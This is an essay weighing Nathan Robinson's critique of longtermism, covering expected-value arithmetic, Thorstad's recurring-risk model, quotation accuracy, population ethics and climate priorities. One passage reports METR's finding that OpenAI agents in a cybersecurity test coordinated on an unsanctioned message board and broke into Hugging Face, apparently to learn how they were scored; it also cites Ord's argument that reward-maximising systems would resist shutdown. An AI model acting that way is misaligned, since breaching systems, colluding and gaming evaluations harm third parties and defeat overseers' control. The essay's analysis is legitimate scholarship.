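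These replies work better for governments than for individual donors. A 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone is very different from a 1 per cent chance that my donation will prevent it. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $10 billion reduces the risk by one in 100,000. A donor who gives $10,000 then reduces it by one in 100 billion. Greaves and MacAskill give this figure as one in ten billion, an arithmetic error, and concede that few everyday decisions depend on probabilities even that small. The concession is important because MacAskill's book advises individuals on what to do with their money and careers.

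Robinson is badly placed to exploit it, however, because he tells his readers to join a mass movement and "add your small drop to the bucket", and almost no individual's drop will be decisive. Lewis makes the same point about votes, petitions and protests. If it makes sense to march when your presence will almost certainly change nothing, a tiny chance of making the difference can't by itself be a reason not to act. Another commenter makes the better objection to Lewis, which is that airlines have millions of flights to learn from. Someone deciding whether to spend a year on AI safety instead has to multiply several guesses, each of which could be wrong by a factor of ten.

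### If the danger never goes away

Thorstad accepts expected value and the total view, but disputes the arithmetic. His paper *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model devised by Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If it is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth nearly a thousand.

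Suppose we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk but can't affect later centuries. The chance of survival rises by *fr*, and surviving is worth *v*/*r*, the value of this century plus that of the expected future. The expected gain is the product of the two, *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only the value of one century, because humanity would face the same danger in every later century.

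This changes the result of the worked example. MacAskill's 80 trillion people come to about 11 billion per century. If Ord's one-in-six risk recurred every century, the future at stake would last about six centuries and contain some 70 billion lives. Cutting the risk by one in a million would then save about 70,000 people, compared with 200,000 for malaria charities, so the charities would do more good even if future people counted fully.

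Thorstad finds that more optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than we might expect. Even if the value of each century grew with the square of its distance from now, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth would gain only four and a half times the value of the present century. He also recalculates Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost of saving a year of life by preventing pandemics. Adding a 20 per cent risk per century from all causes raises one of their ranges from between $18 and $50 to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. Bostrom considers reducing risk by one in 100 million. Thorstad points out that the risk per century would have to fall to around two in a million for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years.

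Longtermists can escape this by arguing that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall and stay low. If it fell to one in 10,000 per century after this one, the cut in the worked example would save about 57 million people over MacAskill's timescale. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported, and Torres's point about cluelessness is strong here, because the hypothesis requires a forecast about centuries we know nothing about. But longtermists don't have to be confident of it. Even with a 1 per cent chance that it is true, the cut would save more than half a million lives in expectation, which is still more than the malaria charities would save. They would then be relying on a small chance of a very long future, which brings back the worry about fanaticism.

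### The case that needs no distant future

None of this affects the middle column of the table. Alexander points out that AI could kill "you and everyone you know", and that this is an easier reason to accept than one about the year 30,000. He cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052. The forecaster Eli Lifland replies that we need longtermism to put existential risk reliably ahead of other causes. Alexander is unsure, because AI still ranks first without longtermism on Lifland's figures, with only animal welfare close behind.

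Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the argument to governments in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They object that the longtermist argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive, which no democracy would accept. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes, and that a policy based on it would reduce existential risk by nearly as much as a strongly longtermist one.

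In the worked example, a project costing $1 billion cuts extinction risk by one in a million, which saves about 340 Americans in expectation. US agencies value each death avoided at more than $10 million, so the benefit to Americans alone exceeds $3 billion. But the project saves far fewer lives per dollar than malaria charities, which save a life for a two-thousandth of the agencies' figure. A government that already pays for safer roads on these terms therefore has good reason to fund the project, while a donor who wants to save as many living people as possible would need a much larger reduction in risk for the same money.

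### Robinson's dismissal of AI risk

The possible reduction in risk depends on the size of the danger, and Robinson demands proof of that danger. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, saying that the physicists who thought a bomb was feasible could explain how to build one. He quotes the computer scientist Erik Larson, who said that people in the field had "no clue" how to build systems that could solve the problems futurists called imminent. Robinson mocks 80,000 Hours for treating better computer-generated pictures of cats in hoodies as a sign that superintelligence is approaching.

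A danger can be worth taking seriously before anyone has proved it exists. Bostrom observes that even an empty cave is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there. Robinson could fairly answer that we can imagine a lion in any cave, so we need some reason to worry about this one. In 2022 the reasons to worry about AI were mostly theoretical, though there were also surveys. Greaves and MacAskill cite one of 352 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from human-level AI was 5 per cent. Robinson also had support from an expert, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, who told him that what effective altruists were selling was "bullshit". The survey shows that his view was not the consensus, but it measures researchers' opinions rather than the risk itself.

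Later results have undermined his doubts about what machines could do. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in analysis open since 1991. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Expectations have also changed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg is not a neutral forecaster, because his company is trying to build it, but the claim that nobody has any idea how to make such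 systems is no longer plausible.

Robinson had a second argument, which mathematical results don't address. He wrote that pocket calculators beat us at arithmetic without turning on us, and that a portrait doesn't climb out of its frame however realistic it becomes. He quoted Ord's argument that a machine trained to maximise its reward would resist being switched off and seek more resources, and said this read like dystopian fiction.

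In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. This is some evidence for Ord's mechanism, in which a system pursuing a goal takes harmful steps that nobody asked for. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because breaking into a company's computers is far from overpowering humanity.

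METR came closer to assessing catastrophe in October 2026, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. It also judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review covers one company at one moment, but it gives Robinson some support, since METR thought such a catastrophe unlikely for the time being. It gives him no reason to expect the risk to stay low as the models improve.

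Robinson did worry about other dangers from computing, including swarms of armed drones, convincing fakes, lost jobs, and ordinary people finding it easier to make dangerous weapons. That last fear overlaps with the longtermists' fear of engineered pandemics. He also wrote that the outcome would depend heavily on our political system. Greaves and MacAskill describe a scenario that should concern him for that reason, in which an authoritarian ruler uses an obedient AI police force to prevent rebellion and an obedient AI army to prevent a coup.

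## Does Robinson read the longtermists fairly?

An effective altruist who shared Robinson's essay online complained that it quoted Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom out of context, but gave no examples. Most of the quotations are accurate. Robinson makes mistakes more often when he explains what the quotations mean.

### Which longtermism?

Robinson writes in his Current Affairs essay that longtermists want us to "care far more about the very far future" than about people alive today. That description fits strong longtermism better than it fits What We Owe the Future, where MacAskill calls the long-term future only a key moral priority.

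Longtermists have made this mistake easy to make by using the word "longtermism" in different senses, sometimes in work co-written by the same person, Hilary Greaves. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define the word much as MacAskill's book does. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, however, Greaves and Tarsney say they will call the strong thesis "simply longtermism".

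Robinson knew about the milder definition. He mentions that MacAskill gave it to Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, and he treats it as respectable cover for something stranger. MacAskill has defended stronger views than the one he led with in that interview. But he wasn't hiding them, since he and Greaves had published them under the title "The Case for Strong Longtermism".

### "Simply ignore"

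Robinson's most damaging quotation comes from "The Case for Strong Longtermism". Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when we evaluate actions, we can "in the first instance often simply ignore" their effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects are "little more than tie-breakers". Robinson quotes both remarks correctly, including the qualifications "in the first instance" and "often".

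In context, the passage describes a way of choosing between projects. Suppose a donor has a hundred options. She ranks them by their expected effects on the far future, keeps the best five, and then picks the one that does the most good in the near term. She would reject an outstanding housing project that ranked sixth without considering its near-term benefits. So for someone who could fund anything, Robinson is roughly right when he says that longtermists think housing and healthcare matter little unless they affect the far future.

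But Robinson was quoting an old draft, a working paper of September 2019 headed "Work in Progress". Greaves and MacAskill replaced it on 14 June 2021, according to *The case for strong longtermism june 2021 update*, a comparison of the two versions. The revision, which came out more than a year before Robinson's essay, omits the "ignore" and "tie-breakers" sentences. In their place, Greaves and MacAskill say that the search for the best options can begin with far-future effects alone. This wording is more tactful, but the donor would still draw up her shortlist in much the same way.

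Robinson should have told readers that he was quoting a superseded version. In his defence, nobody had drawn attention to the deletion. It is missing from both the comparison and the Global Priorities Institute's list of main changes in *New Global Priorities Institute working papers* (2021). That list covers a new definition, more detail on existential risks, and new sections on fanaticism and cluelessness. The paper is now the second chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online.

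Two other revisions weaken Robinson's reading more than the deletion of that sentence does. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill thought their thesis probably also held for many decisions within a single cause. In the 2021 version, they call it "possible, but far from obvious" that it holds for government policy in a narrow area. The claim they defend therefore does not cover a housing minister choosing between two rent policies, and nothing in the revised paper implies that she should ignore her tenants. They also now compare bednets with the best far-future benefits that we can get "without net near-future harm", so their argument does not rely on projects that hurt people now to help people later.

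### Two quotations that came through Torres

Robinson relies heavily on Torres, whose earlier essays on longtermism had drawn a long reply from Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom ran. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit accuses Torres of selective quotation. One of her examples is Bostrom's statement that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. Torres had left out the opening words, "For standard utilitarians", though Bostrom was working out what utilitarianism implies and, Balwit says, is not even a consequentialist. (Consequentialists judge acts only by their results, and utilitarians are the best-known kind.)

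Robinson repeats the quotation but introduces it with "on the basic utilitarian framework", which supplies the same qualification as the missing words. Bostrom also addresses the main lesson of "Astronomical Waste" to "standard utilitarians" in his abstract, so Robinson reports him fairly. But to use the remark against longtermists in general, Robinson has to show that they are standard utilitarians. He mostly assumes this, and it isn't true of Ord, whose case for protecting humanity also appeals to what we owe earlier generations.

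Robinson is a little less careful with another of Bostrom's remarks. Following Torres, he says that Bostrom dismisses help for the global poor as one of the "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" on which people waste their resources. Bostrom did write dismissively of feel-good projects, but his sentence does not give helping the poor as an example. It is still a natural inference. Peter Singer, who is friendly to effective altruism, read the passage the same way and thought the language harsh.

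The other quotation from Torres is about whose life to save. Robinson says that "one prominent Effective Altruist" has argued that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal". The remark comes from the 2013 dissertation of the philosopher Nick Beckstead, whom Robinson doesn't name. Robinson keeps the condition but leaves out Beckstead's reason, which makes it sound as if Beckstead thought rich people's lives were worth more in themselves.

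Balwit explains that Beckstead gives every life the same intrinsic value. He was arguing that somebody in a rich country might be better placed to help later generations, by preventing a catastrophe or inventing an important technology. His condition that other things be equal also matters a great deal in practice, because they are not equal. If saving an American life cost as much as US agencies are willing to pay, it would cost some 2,000 times as much as saving a life with bednets. A donor would then have to think the American life 2,000 times as useful to the future before preferring to save it.

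Balwit also writes that Beckstead joined Giving What We Can in 2010, when it dealt only with global poverty. Its members give part of their income to effective charities, and he donated thousands of dollars to fighting poverty as a graduate student living on about $20,000 a year. This is good evidence that he wasn't callous, but it doesn't make his argument more acceptable. If the two rescues cost the same, his reasoning would still favour the person in the rich country because she is more useful.

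Many people find that repellent, and medical ethicists often say that a doctor shouldn't treat one patient before another because she has the more useful job. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill reply that any good case for this rule depends on special features of medicine. For example, patients need to trust their doctors, and a public health service shouldn't express odious views about whose life matters more. They think private donors don't face these problems. They may be right about trust, but a large charity that openly rescued productive people first would surely express an odious view too. Robinson has good reason to object to Beckstead's principle, even though it would rarely lead a donor to neglect the poor.

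### Numbers and good lives

Robinson defines the repugnant conclusion as the idea that "maximizing the number of human beings" matters more than making sure their lives are very good. This is wrong, because on the total view a population's value depends on its total wellbeing, not on its size as such, so a larger population can easily be worse than a smaller one.

The table illustrates this with invented figures. The last column applies a *critical level* of 2, meaning that adding a life improves the world only if the person's wellbeing is above 2.

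| Population | Wellbeing of each person | Value on the total view (billions) | Value with a critical level of 2 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 | 980 |
| 150 billion | 5 | 750 | 450 |
| 300 billion | 5 | 1,500 | 900 |
| 400 billion | 5 | 2,000 | 1,200 |

On the total view, 150 billion people with poor lives are worse than ten billion with excellent ones, but 300 billion with poor lives would be better. Robinson goes on to say, correctly, that on this view a colossal number of lives barely worth living is better than a small number of blissful ones.

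Robinson leaves out MacAskill's moral uncertainty. MacAskill gives some weight to theories of population that he thinks are probably mistaken, and Plant reports that this leads him to adopt a "low but positive critical level". With that level, the ten billion excellent lives in the table are better than 300 billion poor ones but worse than 400 billion. A critical level rules out the most extreme cases, because every life below it counts against a population, but lives slightly above it produce nearly the same problem. Plant considers MacAskill's position practically identical to the total view, so Robinson's omission makes little difference here.

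Robinson can also fairly say that MacAskill "entertains" the repugnant conclusion. MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a statement saying that we need not reject a theory just because it leads to this conclusion. Plant worries that this could give readers a false impression of consensus, when many philosophers still reject the total view outright.

MacAskill himself writes of "a moral case for space settlement," and his view implies one if the settlers would have good enough lives. He also counts having children as one way individuals can do good. But settling space isn't one of the book's main proposals.

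Robinson makes a more serious mistake when he presents longtermism as ordinary concern for the future plus the goal of producing as many descendants as possible. Greaves and MacAskill had argued in their 2019 draft that strong longtermism holds even if we set aside every project that would increase the population. Their 2021 version describes the danger of a permanent dictatorship enforced by AI. Preventing one might not add anyone to the future population, but it could greatly improve future people's lives. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about population, but they don't think the case for preventing such a dictatorship does.

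### Climate change and the ranking of careers

Robinson's essay makes 80,000 Hours look worse than MacAskill. He reports that in 2022 its highest priorities were AI, research into priorities, building effective altruism and preventing pandemics. Nuclear security, better decision-making by institutions and extreme climate risks were in a second group. He quotes the organisation fairly when he reports that it would "love to see more people working on" climate change but would be more excited to see them work on its top problems.

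Robinson's sarcastic paraphrase is that "other people clearly have the climate problem under control". 80,000 Hours had said that climate change was much less neglected than its other priorities, with spending of probably more than $640 billion a year. Greaves and MacAskill knew of only one major foundation focused on the safety of advanced AI, and it spent less than $30 million a year. Another $30 million would double that foundation's spending but add only about 0.005 per cent to climate spending. Since people tend to fund the best opportunities first, 80,000 Hours expects additional money or work to achieve more in the smaller field.

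This rule of thumb is reasonable but can fail. A problem that needs several trillion dollars may still be badly underfunded at $640 billion, and a lack of money may not be the main obstacle. If political opposition is what most hinders cutting emissions, there could be plenty of engineers working on the problem but too few organisers. Robinson comes close to this point in a footnote, where he complains that effective altruists look for projects where one person can make the most difference and neglect what people could achieve together.

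Robinson's main error is to treat a list of where one more person would help most as a list of which problems matter most. He says 80,000 Hours considers recruiting effective altruists a more obvious moral priority than preventing war between nuclear powers. Yet he has just quoted the organization as saying that great power conflict could be "as pressing" as its top problems, and that it hadn't looked into the matter as much.

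He makes a similar slip about why effective altruists put preventing extinction first. He says it is because extinction would stop many "Units Of Well-Being" from coming into existence. But the passage he quotes from 80,000 Hours gives a different reason, that as long as civilisation survives, "we'll have the chance to solve all our other problems". Someone who saw no value in creating extra people could agree with that. 80,000 Hours may well have held both views, but this passage is poor evidence for the one Robinson attributes to it.

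Balwit separates three questions about climate change that critics tend to conflate: whether longtermists care about it, whether it could cause extinction or permanent collapse, and whether to call it an existential risk. Longtermists disagree about the second question, partly because warming might make war between great powers more likely or make it harder to recover from another disaster. A longtermist who thinks climate change couldn't cause extinction can still want to stop it, just as someone who distinguishes murder from genocide can oppose both.

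Robinson's footnote on Bostrom shows why he remains suspicious. Bostrom calls the effects of unchecked emissions "a huge harm" but says that other influences on growth will "completely swamp" their economic cost, noting that world output grew by about 3,700 per cent in the twentieth century. Robinson says this downplays the harm, and he has a point, because growth elsewhere doesn't help a farmer whose fields are under the sea, and figures for world output don't show her loss.

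Robinson quotes *What We Owe the Future* on other subjects, but his essay never mentions MacAskill's support for clean energy, which MacAskill uses as a benchmark for longtermist projects. This is a serious omission in an essay that accuses the movement of neglecting the climate. MacAskill also calls it a "colossal injustice" that the countries which did least to cause climate change will probably suffer most from it. Another passage in the book would have suited Robinson, because in it MacAskill argues for leaving accessible fossil fuels in the ground partly so that survivors of a collapse could industrialise again.

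### Harm for the greater good

In another footnote, Robinson says it would be easy to write an effective altruist defence of Stalinism, since one has to break eggs to make "the long-term moral omelet". Greaves and MacAskill had already addressed this in their 2021 revision. They ask whether the French Revolution's good long-term consequences, if it had any, would justify the guillotine. They answer no, because an absolute or nearly absolute prohibition is much more plausible for acts this serious, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good.

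The second reason is weaker than it looks, because people who commit atrocities for the sake of the future usually believe that they have no alternative, so the case against atrocities must rest mainly on the prohibition. Still, Robinson should have told his readers that Greaves and MacAskill had considered the objection and rejected the atrocities. He does admit, in the same footnote, that effective altruists deny being strict utilitarians, and that he has never heard one defend murdering a man in exchange for a large donation.

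Robinson fears that longtermists will ask living people to make sacrifices for an imagined future, and a different part of the paper would have supported that fear better than the deleted remark about tie-breakers. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when enough is at stake, people lose some of their ordinary freedom to put their own lives first. Their example is wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and accept serious danger. They think that giving to a different charity or choosing a different career would demand far less, but they conclude that we ought to do "a lot more for the far future". They leave open how much more a society might have to give up.

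### Changes since 2022

MacAskill returned to the subject in 2025 with *Better Futures*, a series of essays about the quality of the future rather than bare survival. An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, but its future if it does will be only a fifth as good as it could be. The expected value is 18 per cent of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise that to 20 per cent, while making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 90 per cent.

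The essays are strong evidence against the view that MacAskill puts numbers before good lives. But they lend some support to Robinson's complaint that longtermists in 2022 were preoccupied with extinction, since MacAskill presents his approach as an alternative to the usual focus on survival.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours moved further from Robinson by announcing that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of advanced AI go well. The priority he found most ridiculous now dominates its work. But one reason it gave was that such systems might arrive within a few years, which should concern even someone who cares only about people alive today.
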